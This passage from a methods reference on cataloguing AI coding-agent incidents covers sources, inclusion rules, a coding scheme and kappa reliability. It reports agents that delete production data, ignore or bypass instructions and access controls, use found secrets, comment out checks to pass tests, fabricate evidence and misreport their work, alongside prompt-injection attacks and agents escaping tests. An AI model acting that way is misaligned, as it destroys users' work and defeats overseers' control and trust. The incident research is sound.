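A final field should state how someone verified the restoration. According to besthub.dev, Grigorev checked that the table of course answers again held 1,943,200 records. This is good evidence that that table was restored, but it does not show that the other tables were complete.

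## Collecting agent incidents: sources, inclusion rules and existing catalogs

GitLab's postmortem is unusually complete. Researchers who study agent incidents usually have to piece them together from bug trackers, news stories, company accounts, chat logs and security databases, and their findings depend heavily on the source. Al Hasan and Biswas read complaints on GitHub and rated 150 of 547 failures (27%) as critical. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined logs of everyday coding sessions and found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of 16,118 episodes (0.07%). Claude Code is common in both collections, so differences between agents probably explain little of this gap. People file complaints mostly about serious damage, so small misunderstandings are more likely to appear in session logs.

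### What each source shows and misses

| Source | What it shows | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issue trackers | Users' complaints, sometimes with commands and the agent's replies | Users who do not complain, products without a public tracker, the vendor's side |
| News stories | Who suffered harm and how the company responded | The mechanism, and small losses |
| Company postmortems | Times, causes and recovery attempts, from people with access to logs | Failures that the company prefers not to publish |
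| Session logs | The user's requests, the agent's actions and sessions without any failure | Events outside the conversation, and rare disasters |
| Security advisories | A flaw in a product, the affected versions and the fix | Accidents in which every component worked as documented |

News stories can report the damage accurately but misidentify who caused it. Wang and colleagues came across a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

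Postmortems explain causes better, but with coding agents the evidence may be split among several parties. The user has the conversation, the hosting company has the database logs and backups, and the model's developer may have a record of the requests. At PocketOS, Crane could describe the agent's task, but only Railway knew which backups had survived. According to Wang and colleagues, public reports of any type also seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output that came just before the harmful action.

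Security advisories identify flaws in specific products, and the CVE program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. CVE-2025-55284, for example, concerns Claude Code before version 1.0.4, whose default list of permitted commands made it possible to read files without authorization and send data to outside servers. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, point out that a dangerous setup can also consist only of components that work as documented. The DataTalks.Club deletion fits this description, because Terraform removed exactly what its state file listed and there was nothing to patch. Advisories also include flaws that have never caused harm, so they can't be used to count incidents.

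### The GitHub issue study

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 coding models and agent frameworks but dropped the six frameworks because most complaints about them concerned interface bugs, local setup and similar problems. The trackers for the other 13 contained 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on each issue, and 789 passed by majority. The first author and two annotators read these and removed setup errors, ordinary bugs and feature requests that users had presented as safety concerns. This left 547 failures, or 3.3% of the original issues. The filtering put precision ahead of completeness, so it probably missed failures with thin descriptions.

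Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of faults in the frameworks themselves. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, they collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 repositories and sorted a sample of 385 into 34 fault types. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of these faults, and changes in outside software libraries caused 21.9%. Such faults can stop an agent from working without the agent harming anything, so they do not belong in an incident count, although they may contribute to an incident.

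Al Hasan and Biswas based their taxonomy on the 547 failures and 185 research papers. It has 33 risk types in seven dimensions: system safety, security and privacy, functional integrity, trust and transparency, maintainability, behavioral alignment, and a group that includes biased code and copyright violations. The table lists the eight most common types. One failure can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

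| Risk type | Failures | Share of 547 | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | Ignored an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Deleted data, code or system files without authorization |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Got around an access control or left its permitted folder |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Lost track of earlier instructions or of the project's state |
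| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Claimed without evidence to have done or checked something |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | Invented evidence, such as a test log |
| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | Presented flawed or unchecked work as safe |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 8.0% | Exposed passwords or other sensitive data |

"Deception" here describes the agent's output and implies no intention to deceive. Researchers had paid little attention to the three most common types. Two of the 185 papers covered constraint violations, and none covered destructive operations or authorization bypasses.

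The severity scale has five levels:

1. *Negligible*: a trivial matter of style.
2. *Low*: a maintenance problem, such as needless restructuring of code.
3. *Medium*: silent degradation, for instance when an agent gets past a failing test by commenting out security checks.
4. *High*: a severe failure that people can repair, but only with much manual work.
5. *Critical*: immediate and irreversible harm.

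Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical, with 176 at level 4 and 150 at level 5. The failures degraded a system in 411 cases, lost data in 170, breached security in 101 and cost money in 48.

The scale combines how much damage was done with how hard it is to undo. Level 5 includes both the unnecessary $2,400 cloud bill and a session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. Only a refund from the provider could recover the money, but a developer with a remote copy of the repository might have restored the code in minutes.

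Agents committed 125 constraint violations and 77 destructive operations during bug fixing, and 90 and 65 during setup and configuration. There were 18 failures during optimization and 46 during documentation. Failures were also more severe in bug fixing and setup, where 65.1% and 68.4% were rated high or critical, than in optimization and documentation, where more than half were rated level 3 or below. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the danger grows with the agent's power to change its environment. This is plausible because an agent that only writes documentation has little opportunity to delete a database. But their counts cannot establish it, since developers may ask agents to fix bugs much more often than to optimize code. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that a collection of failures cannot give a failure rate for each task.

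### Complaints as evidence

A complaint on GitHub is one party's account and rarely includes a full record of what the agent ran. The user who lost 3,421 lines described an eight-hour session that had compromised 23 days of work. Al Hasan and Biswas give the loss as 23 days of work in one place and more than eight hours in another. Nobody can determine which figure is more accurate without the repository. The user's understandable anger is another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

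Some complaints rely on the agent's own explanation. In one, the agent wrote that it had been taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of fixing it. The study cites this as an example of "reward exploitation", which it lists as a contributing factor in 122 failures, and it lists "instruction prioritization failure" in 244. Both labels describe processes inside the model that users can't observe. Agents are also unreliable about facts that a program can check. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The risk types are better supported than the contributing factors, because a user can see that an agent ignored an instruction but can only guess why.

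Public trackers also overrepresent some products. All 19 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas cite individually come from Claude Code's tracker. They attribute the concentration on a few tools to those tools' popularity and active trackers, and they warn that public repositories probably underrepresent companies that handle failures internally. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became known through customers' posts, so a search limited to GitHub could easily have missed both. A user who restores the data within five minutes may never report the loss.

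### Finding failures through pushback

Session logs capture many failures that nobody would report. Tang and colleagues combined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Developers had made 14,789 of these public as project files saved by SpecStory, a tool that records conversations with coding agents. The other 5,785 came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs through a service called Entire.io.

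The researchers looked for pushback, where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It had to support every suspected failure with quotations.

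This produced 29,896 episodes, many of them wrong. The model sometimes flagged behavior that the developer had accepted, or attributed a problem to the agent when the cause lay outside the log. A second pass removed 13,778 episodes and left 16,118. Two experts then judged a sample of 200 and estimated that 93% of the remaining episodes were genuine.

The most common problem was again a violated constraint, which occurred in 38% of the episodes. Agents misread the developer's intention in 27%, misreported their own work in 23% and wrote faulty code in 18%. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage to the system that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 cases. In one of them, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another, an agent finalized a release without confirmation.

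The true number of damaging failures may be higher, because the study counts only failures that the developer mentions to the agent, and a developer who discovers a missing database may leave the conversation and start restoring it. The researchers also shortened long messages from the agent, to as little as 500 characters in very long sessions, so GPT-5.4 could miss a destructive command that nobody commented on. SpecStory keeps its logs inside the project folder, so an agent that wipes the folder may also wipe the logs. Severity was also the hardest property to label. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity label matched the researchers' in only 64%, which is weak support for a category with 11 members.

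Even if the count is accurate, it amounts to about one hard-to-reverse case per 1,900 sessions, so a researcher would need an enormous number of logs to study such cases in detail. Recovery is also hard to study from the logs, because 91% of the episodes have no visible resolution.

Damage was more widespread in command-line sessions than in code-editor sessions. Among episodes that damaged a system, 31% of command-line cases affected the project as a whole, for instance through a deployment or a commit to the wrong branch, compared with 13% of editor cases. Damage extended outside the project in 8% of command-line cases and 2% of editor cases. The two groups involved different agents and tasks, so the command line itself may not be the cause.

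Constraint violations are the most common failure in both the GitHub issues and the session logs, with almost the same share in each. This agreement is better evidence than either result alone, since the GitHub issues overrepresent disasters and the session logs contain mostly minor friction. But both sources include a failure only if a user objected to it, and broken instructions are easy to notice and complain about. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers more often fix small coding errors themselves without telling the agent. The two sources may therefore agree partly because users are more likely to complain about broken instructions.

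### The ROGUE-AI catalog

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a catalog of agent incidents as part of ROGUE-AI, a framework for rebuilding incidents and testing their reported causes. They count an event if an agent used a tool and its action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The catalog includes events in real use, attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, failures in vendors' own tests, and attack campaigns described in threat reports, but it excludes research prototypes.

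Language models searched the web in six rounds and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open. The results were:

- 168 records were correct.
- 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name.
- 2 contradicted their sources, including the one about the Swedish television show.
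- 7 remained unconfirmed.

About three in ten records contained an error, though most errors were in details. A weakness of the checking is that language models did it, and a person stepped in only when no model could confirm a source. One of the researchers reread 30 incidents and agreed with every label for the attacker and the cause, but this did not test the dates and numbers.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the criteria for a possible replication. The main requirement was that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. This excluded incidents where a vendor's infrastructure failed or an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Only 29 of the 199 depended on news stories alone. Coding agents accounted for 67, more than any other type of agent.

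| Cause of the coding-agent incidents | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 27 | The agent obeyed text in a web page, file or message that it should have treated as data |
| Wrong target | 21 | It acted on the wrong environment, path, account or resource |
| Unchecked authority | 6 | It took a major step that would normally need a confirmation or limit |
| Instruction disregard | 6 | It broke an explicit rule from its user |
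| Untrusted component | 4 | It used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval |
| Failure escalation | 2 | Its attempt to recover from an error caused the harm |
| Goal overreach | 1 | It left the scope of its task to reach its goal |

The ranking of causes changes when demonstrations are separated from real harm. Across all types of agent, 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in the wild. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated, and 76 of those were prompt injections. The remaining 38 came from vendors' tests and threat reports.

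Only two of the catalog's prompt injections caused harm in the wild, so at least 25 of the 27 coding incidents in the table's first row come from the other groups. Of the catalog's 25 wrong-target incidents, 23 happened in the wild, including at least 19 of the 21 coding cases. Wrong target is the most common cause of documented real-world harm by coding agents, although prompt injection is the most common cause in the catalog as a whole.

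Attacks may be underrepresented in the catalog, because a victim who would notice a deletion may never learn of a data theft, and a thief has no reason to publish a report. The share of attacks also depends on how cases are grouped. The catalog keeps ten attack campaigns separate from the 72 incidents in the wild, and including them raises the share of cases with an attacker from 14% (10 of 72) to 24% (20 of 82).

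Other catalogs have different purposes. The Agent Incident Registry labels each incident's mechanism and the strength of the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organization, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades overreach and deception by how much human oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The DataTalks.Club deletion would presumably rank low on that scale because Grigorev approved the command, even though the deletion destroyed far more than many acts of deliberate cheating. The catalog suits research on agents that evade control, but an engineer who wants to prevent data loss would need a different ranking.

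### Near misses

None of these collections is good at finding near misses. Al Hasan and Biswas include at least one among their 547 failures. In that case, Claude Code relied on eight-day-old project notes, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting it and building a new one. The agent later wrote that it "would have broken a working production system". The study lists the case under lost functionality, although none was lost.

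Salomon and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. Three developers on one team had switched off the setting that made their agents ask for approval before each command, and their development environments contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and its data, on production systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developer had recently created them and meant to rebuild them. The company's review found that the commands were authorized and that no production data was lost, so it did not record an incident.

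Both commands count as near misses, but the agents made no mistake. They deleted the tables the developer wanted deleted, unlike Replit's agent when it broke the code freeze a second time. If a collection treated these events alike, routine maintenance would soon outnumber the near misses caused by agent error. A field recording whether the user had authorized the action would distinguish them.

The two commands are still worth recording because nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from an important one, and a different task could have led an agent to delete customer data. Salomon and colleagues call this kind of dangerous setup an *agentic posture vulnerability* and propose keeping a record of it. The record lists the affected agents, credentials and systems, how long the exposure has lasted, and who is responsible for fixing it. Both `DROP TABLE` commands would be linked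 to it as evidence. It stays open until somebody restricts the access, adds a control or formally accepts the risk.

The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. The three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security products for coding agents. The underlying logs are confidential, and the paper makes no claim about how common such setups are. It does show that near misses can be found in agent and database logs, where the company found both commands. Nobody complained about either command, so neither would have appeared in a news story, an issue tracker or the study by Tang and colleagues.

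A company could find near misses by searching its logs for destructive commands that reached production without causing harm, or that a permission check or a person stopped. Interruptions alone are too broad a signal, because most of them probably have nothing to do with danger. Baumann and colleagues, whose session data Tang and colleagues reuse, found that users interrupt agents in 5% of interactions. Outside researchers will rarely get such logs. They should list near misses separately and not treat the length of that list as an estimate of how often near misses occur.

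### A collection protocol

Researchers building a new collection should search with fixed queries, as the Cloud Outage Study did for each service and month. For agents, a query could join a product's name with "deleted", "wiped" or "database", plus neutral words such as "postmortem" to find other types of failure. Researchers can use the same words to search issue trackers. They should decide in advance how many results to read, log every address and save a copy of each page, since posts disappear. They should also search in several languages, because the most detailed account of the July 2026 migration was in Russian.

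Written inclusion rules come next, before anyone starts screening. Shah and colleagues learned how much this matters when two annotators chose repositories for their study. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.32 at first and rose to 0.83 after they had discussed their differences and refined the criteria. The rules should state what counts as an agent's action, what counts as harm and how to treat tests. Applied to known cases, they might give these results:

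| Case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Incident | The agent's command removed a customer's live records |
| Unneeded cloud database | Incident | The customer lost money |
| Agents in an OpenAI security test that broke into Hugging Face | Incident | The test reached a real company |
| Proposal to delete a working login system | Near miss, if the agent could have proceeded without approval | The agent had begun a harmful change, but the system survived |
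| Authorized `DROP TABLE` commands | Near miss, marked as authorized | A destructive command reached production without harm |
| Attack that researchers showed on their own test account | Demonstrated failure | No outside party suffered harm |
| Oversized database change that the developer rejected | Exclude | The only cost was effort |
| Swedish television show | Exclude | People made the mistake |

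Each event should have one record, however many articles describe it. The AI Incident Database's five reports on Replit would be five sources in a single record. One report can also describe several events. In a complaint that Al Hasan and Biswas discuss, a developer had forbidden Claude Code to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and falsely claimed to have undone the change. It also added a library that crashed the production system. Al Hasan and Biswas count this as one failure with several labels, while the method of Tang and colleagues would probably produce three episodes. A workable rule is to create one record for each harmful action that caused its own damage. This complaint would then produce two records linked to the same session, one for the configuration change and one for the library, with the false claim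 as a field in the first.

The collectors should then check every record against the most direct source. Wang and colleagues rank a company's own postmortem highest, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, the victim's account and, last, news stories. This ranking is a sensible default, but it does not suit every field in a record. Logs are the best source for the command that was run, the data's owner usually knows best what is missing, and the hosting company knows which backups exist. Vendors also have an interest in making their products look good. The record should therefore cite a source for each important field and keep both versions if two good sources disagree. If a language model does the checking, a person should recheck a random sample.

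Finally, the collectors should log every item they exclude, with its address, the date and the reason for excluding it. They can then recognize a debunked story if it turns up in a later search, and other researchers can apply different inclusion rules without starting again. A second person should review a random sample of the exclusions. For example, if 3 of 200 sampled items turn out to be real incidents, a collection that rejected 15,000 items has probably missed around 225.

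## A coding scheme for agent incidents and how to test its reliability

Once a collection has one checked record per event, it needs labels that mean the same thing in every record. Each published scheme provides some of these labels. Wang and colleagues give every incident a single root cause. Al Hasan and Biswas combine the damage and the difficulty of repair in one severity score. Kumar and colleagues record who acted and whether anyone suffered harm, but their sources never contained enough information to fill in the field for the agent's tool permissions. The scheme below is this reference's own proposal, which borrows from all of these schemes and from the cloud outage studies. Nobody has yet tried it on a full collection.

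### The fields

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Event status | Incident, near miss or demonstrated failure |
| Agent's causal role | Acted with approval of the step, acted while a person watched, acted unseen, or gave advice that a person carried out |
| Task | What the user had asked for, such as a bug fix, a migration or a clean-up |
| Harmful action | The command or request, and whether it acted on files, inside a database or on infrastructure |
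| Causes | Any number of tags in each of three layers |
| Spread | What the agent meant to change, and what the action reached |
| Detection | Who noticed the harm, and how long after the action |
| Recovery | Each attempt and its result, and what was permanently lost |
| Severity | How far the harm extended and, separately, how hard it was to undo |
| Strength of evidence | A grade for each of the other fields |

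Every field also accepts "unknown" for cases that the sources do not settle, which coders must distinguish from "none". Kumar and colleagues make the same distinction for guardrails, the controls meant to stop an agent. In 390 of their 487 records, the sources do not reveal how the controls performed. If the coders had entered "no working control" for these, it would have looked as if 80% of the events happened without one. Fields full of unknowns are useless for statistics, and Kumar and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Such fields are still worth keeping, because the gaps show what companies would have to disclose.

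Kumar and colleagues use four values for the causal role. The agent acted in 380 of their records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and someone only elicited a response from it in two. For coding agents, the largest group needs to be divided because it includes both commands that someone approved and commands that nobody saw. Coders should classify the agent by the authority it exercised during the event, not by how the product is advertised. On this basis, Kumar and colleagues call the Replit agent semi-autonomous, because it ran several consequential commands without individual approval, but within a task that the user had given it.

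They also flag 113 records whose causal role is debatable. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which the agent acted, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one reassigns the debatable cases. The proposed scheme should use the same flag to show how much a result depends on debatable cases.

The harmful action field includes the level of the action because the level can determine whether data is recoverable, even when two commands destroy the same rows. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted a group of tables from inside a database asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different. At PocketOS the agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards against infrastructure deletions, in that case a snapshot.

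Severity has two parts. The first is whether the harm affected part of a project, a whole project, or people outside it. The second is whether the user could undo the harm alone, could undo it only with outside help, or could not undo it at all.

The evidence grades, from strongest to weakest, are a log or other direct record, an account by someone in a position to know, a secondhand account, and an inference by the coder. Kumar and colleagues give each record a single grade, rating 457 as high confidence and 30 as medium. One grade per record is too coarse for the Replit incident, where the chief executive confirmed the deletion but nobody has established what the command did. An agent's explanation of its own action should count as no better than an inference.

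### Why "human", "bug" and "configuration" are not enough

Suppose a coder applied the tags of Gunawi and colleagues to the DataTalks.Club deletion. "Human" fits, because Grigorev let the command run and blamed himself. "Configuration" fits loosely, because an old state file determined what Terraform destroyed, although the file was accurate. "Bugs" does not fit, since Terraform worked as documented. The coder would enter "human" and "configuration", and would have entered the same tags if Grigorev had typed `terraform destroy` himself. The tags omit the agent's decision to stop deleting single resources and destroy everything in the state file.

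These tags describe different kinds of things. "Human" identifies an actor, "configuration" identifies a faulty object, and "bug" identifies a defect that a programmer can correct. Cloud researchers could work around this by combining tags. Of the 34 configuration outages in the Cloud Outage Study, 13 also have the bugs tag. But the actor in a cloud outage was either a person or a program that followed fixed instructions. When an agent picks a command, no person has chosen it, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

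Calling every bad decision a bug would also mix up the model with the program that runs it. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate the two in a sample of 15 failures and attributed nine to the model and six to the program. They consider this result preliminary because public reports rarely include a session's internal record. The proposed scheme therefore treats the model and its program together as "the agent" unless a source supports separating them.

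The causal role field already identifies the actor, so the causes can describe what went wrong, in three layers:

- *The agent's decision.* Tags include wrong target, overreach, disregarded instruction, lost instruction, wrong configuration written by the agent, correct configuration misread, false statement, forged evidence, and obedience to text from an untrusted source.
- *The environment.* These are the technical conditions that the agent met, such as a misleading configuration, a credential with too much authority, a deletion that takes effect without a delay, or a backup that disappears with the original.
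- *The organization's controls.* These are practices of people, such as letting destructive commands run without review, never testing a backup, or relying on a written rule that nothing enforces. Each tag names the organization, since the user, the hosting company and the agent's vendor may all have contributed.

Coders add a tag for a condition if the sources support the claim that the harm would have been absent or smaller without it. For the organizational layer, they also need evidence of a decision or omission. Otherwise, they would have to add an organizational tag alongside every environmental one, because somebody always built the environment. Coders who use "wrong target" should look for a second tag that explains it.

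The old cloud tags can stay in a separate column, because they are still the only way to compare agent incidents with two decades of outage studies.

### Decision rules for hard cases

**Wrong target or overreach.** An agent overreaches when it acts outside the scope of its task. The coder can classify an incident as a wrong target if the action would have been part of the task had it hit the target the agent apparently intended, and as overreach otherwise. An action is part of the task if the user requested it or if such work ordinarily requires it.

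At DataTalks.Club, removing the duplicates was the task, so only "wrong target" applies. PocketOS gets both tags. The agent was dealing with a credential mismatch, and nobody had asked it to delete a volume, even in staging. A case from Al Hasan and Biswas shows overreach without a wrong target. A user asked an agent to debug an endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, took secrets from a file and put them in its request. The request went where the agent intended, but nobody had authorized it to use those secrets.

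**Disregarded or lost instruction.** An instruction is *disregarded* if it was in the text that the model received when it chose the action, and *lost* if it was no longer there. Long sessions can lose instructions because the program around the model shortens the earlier conversation to save space. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on OpenClaw that was supposed only to suggest which emails to delete. When the program condensed the conversation, it dropped this instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. In a case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer was writing a filter against offensive usernames. Claude Code asked for permission to change the file, the developer chose "No", and the agent deleted the code anyway. This instruction was almost certainly disregarded, because the developer gave it at that same step.

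Al Hasan and Biswas have similar categories, constraint violation and contextual forgetting, but they define forgetting partly by its result, which is that the agent overrides constraints set earlier in the session. A coder who sees only a broken constraint could choose either category. The choice affects trends as well as single records. Their count of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026, which they tentatively link to models that can handle longer texts. The count would also have fallen, without any change in the models, if coders had gradually moved doubtful cases to constraint violation.

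Without a log, the right entry is usually "broken instruction, type unknown", as it is for the Replit incident. SFist (2025) reports that the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The admission shows that the agent had access to the directive when Lemkin questioned it afterward. Standing instructions normally reach the model with every request, so "disregarded" is the likelier type, but this is an inference.

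The instruction must also cover the action. In its reply to Crane, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive Git commands and said it had broken that rule, but deleting a volume is not a Git command. The agent also cited a rule against guessing, which is too general to count because almost any mistaken action would break it. PocketOS therefore gets no tag for a broken instruction unless somebody publishes a rule that did cover the deletion.

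**False statement or forged evidence.** Al Hasan and Biswas's distinction between deception (an unsupported claim) and fabrication (invented evidence) works well here. A coder can ask whether the agent left anything that another person might mistake for independent proof. In one complaint, an agent invented a Git commit history to explain why its code had crashed, which is fabrication.

In the complaint about a forbidden configuration change, the developer wrote that the agent "stated" that a comparison of the files showed no changes. The agent made a false statement if it only said this, but it forged evidence if it printed an invented comparison. The complaint does not make clear which happened, so the type is unknown.

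A false statement made after a deletion can't have caused the deletion, so coders list it as a cause only if somebody relied on it and the harm grew or lasted longer as a result. Otherwise they enter it under recovery. According to the AI Incident Database, the false claim about rollback in the Replit incident delayed recovery. If that is accurate, the claim counts as a cause of the longer outage.

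### Three incidents side by side

| Field | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event status | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Causal role | Acted without approval of the step | Acted while the owner watched | Acted unseen |
| Task | Building an application; the last request is unknown | Removing duplicate cloud resources | Routine work in staging; details unknown |
| Harmful action | Database command; exact effect unknown | `terraform destroy`, on infrastructure | `volumeDelete` request, on infrastructure |
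| Causes: agent's decision | Wrong target; broken instruction, type unknown; false statement about rollback | Wrong target; correct configuration misread | Overreach; wrong target (inferred) |
| Causes: environment | One database for development and production | Old state file in use; snapshots deleted with the database | Token with too much authority; no delay; backups deleted with the volume |
| Causes: organization's controls | Replit: code freeze existed only as text. SaaStr: unaware of the shared database | Grigorev: two projects in one setup, no review of the deletion, restoration not fully tested | Railway: delay did not cover API requests. PocketOS: token in a file within the agent's reach |
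| Meant to change | Unknown | The duplicates | Probably a staging volume |
| Reached | Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The course platform and its visible snapshots | The production volume and its backups |
| Detection | Delay unknown | Owner, on finding the platform down | PocketOS, within ten minutes |
| Recovery | Data restored; duration unknown | AWS restored a snapshot after about 24 hours | Railway restored the data from a snapshot |
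| Permanently lost | Nothing reported | Nothing reported; one table checked | Nothing, according to Railway |
| Severity | Whole project, effect on outsiders unknown; user could undo it | Students outside the project; needed AWS's help | Customers' businesses; needed Railway's help |
| Main evidence | Customer's posts and the chief executive's confirmation | Owner's postmortem | Accounts by the customer and the hosting company |

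The sources differ on how the Replit data was recovered. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post saying that the rollback worked after all, while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. Both may be right if he started the rollback by hand. The coder should enter the rollback, because Lemkin's account is firsthand, and note Fortune's version.

The DataTalks.Club postmortem supports an entry for what the agent was supposed to delete, but not a tag for breaking an explicit prohibition. Grigorev wrote that he wanted to leave the existing infrastructure untouched, but he did not quote the words he gave the agent.

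Most of the unknowns concern what the agent received and produced before the harmful step. The hosting companies and the owners have explained a good deal about databases, tokens and backups, but no full session log is public for any of the three incidents. The environmental layer is so far the best documented of the three layers, so a study based on these records will tend to find more causes there.

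### The objection to root causes

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complicated systems working, object to naming a root cause at all. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, an anesthesiologist who studied accidents, argued that large systems always contain many small faults and many defenses against them, and that a disaster requires several faults at once. In his view, the choice to single one out has more to do with the wish to place blame than with how the system failed. Hindsight makes this worse, because an action looks more obviously wrong to somebody who knows the outcome. The reports of the VOID, a public database of software incidents, make the same objection to root cause analysis in software companies.

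The two owners' accounts support Cook. Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault," and listed his reliance on the agent, his untested backups and a database that was too easy to delete. Crane described the PocketOS deletion as a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of backup design. Yet the events were similar. In both, an agent ran a deletion the owner had not checked, using access the owner had provided or left where the agent could reach it, and the backups were lost along with the data. If coders copied the cause each owner named, they would attribute one incident to the customer and the other to the vendors.

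Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by always choosing the cause closest to the agent's decision. The choice then doesn't depend on who wrote the report, and the rule suits a study that goes on to test agents. However, it means that most labels describe the agent, whatever else went wrong. "Unchecked authority", their label for a major step that should have needed a confirmation or limit, applies only when no other label fits. The 27 incidents with this label therefore exclude any in which a missing confirmation allowed, for example, a wrong-target deletion. Anyone who used this count to decide whether to build confirmations would underestimate their value.

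Wang and colleagues' own experiments are also evidence against a single cause. They took 208 harmful sessions, returned each to the moment before the harmful step, and let the same model choose that step again with one thing changed. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more, and in 62 of these, two or more different changes each did so. So in about half of the sessions with an identifiable cause, naming only one would discard another that passed the same test.

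The layered scheme keeps every cause that the sources support and lets each analyst choose a main one. Analysts can use different rules to choose the main cause from the same record, as long as they publish those rules.

Even with layers, the investigator must judge how far back to look, and longer reports produce more tags. The Azure researchers could question the responsible engineers and usually found several factors, but a short news story may support only one. The number of tags partly reflects how much the company disclosed, so nobody should use it to rank companies. Cook could also object, with some justice, that a list of tags leaves out how the conditions worked together, so each record should include a short narrative of the events in order.

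### How kappa works

Rules are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which two coders agree, but this is misleading when a tag is rare. If a tag fits one incident in 50, two coders who never use it will agree every time without having learned anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the coders would reach by chance:

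κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide for each whether "overreach" applies. Each uses the tag 30 times.

| | Coder B: tag | Coder B: no tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: tag | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Coder A: no tag | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 23 + 63 = 86 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.86. If each had assigned 30 tags at random, both would have tagged an incident with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and neither would have done so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.28 / 0.42, or about 0.67.

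The coders agreed on 86% of the incidents, but of the 37 that at least one coder tagged, both tagged only 23. A study that relied on one coder would have missed or added a fair number of cases. The estimate of 0.67 is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.83 with 100 incidents, and would be almost twice as wide with 30.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so one field can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa. Wang and colleagues asked a model to relabel their 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the existing labels. It matched those labels on whether an attacker was present in 66 incidents (92%) and on the root cause in only 55 (76%), but kappa was 0.68 for the attacker and 0.70 for the cause. Chance agreement was about 0.74 for the attacker, because most of these incidents had none, and only about 0.21 for the cause, which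 had many possible labels.

When chance agreement is high, a single disagreement also changes kappa more. One more disagreement about the attacker would have lowered that tag's kappa by about 0.05, while one more about the cause would have lowered its kappa by less than 0.02. Studies should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements for each tag, because readers can't tell from kappa alone how many cases it depends on.

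### The published checks

| Study | Who compared labels | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Two trained annotators with the first author | 30 and 39 GitHub issues | κ = 0.93 and 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two language models with each other | 252 incidents, six kinds of label | κ = 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | A third model with the final labels | 72 incidents | κ = 0.68 and 0.70 |
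| Wang and colleagues | One author with the final labels | 30 incidents | Agreed on all 30; no kappa |
| Kumar and colleagues | A second reviewer who saw the first labels | 487 records | No agreement statistic |

The annotators of Al Hasan and Biswas first labeled 100 issues together, and the researchers then compared their labels with those of the author who had built the original codebook. The scores show that this author could teach the scheme to two colleagues, not that people code better than models. Users of a shared codebook would have only the written rules and might do worse.

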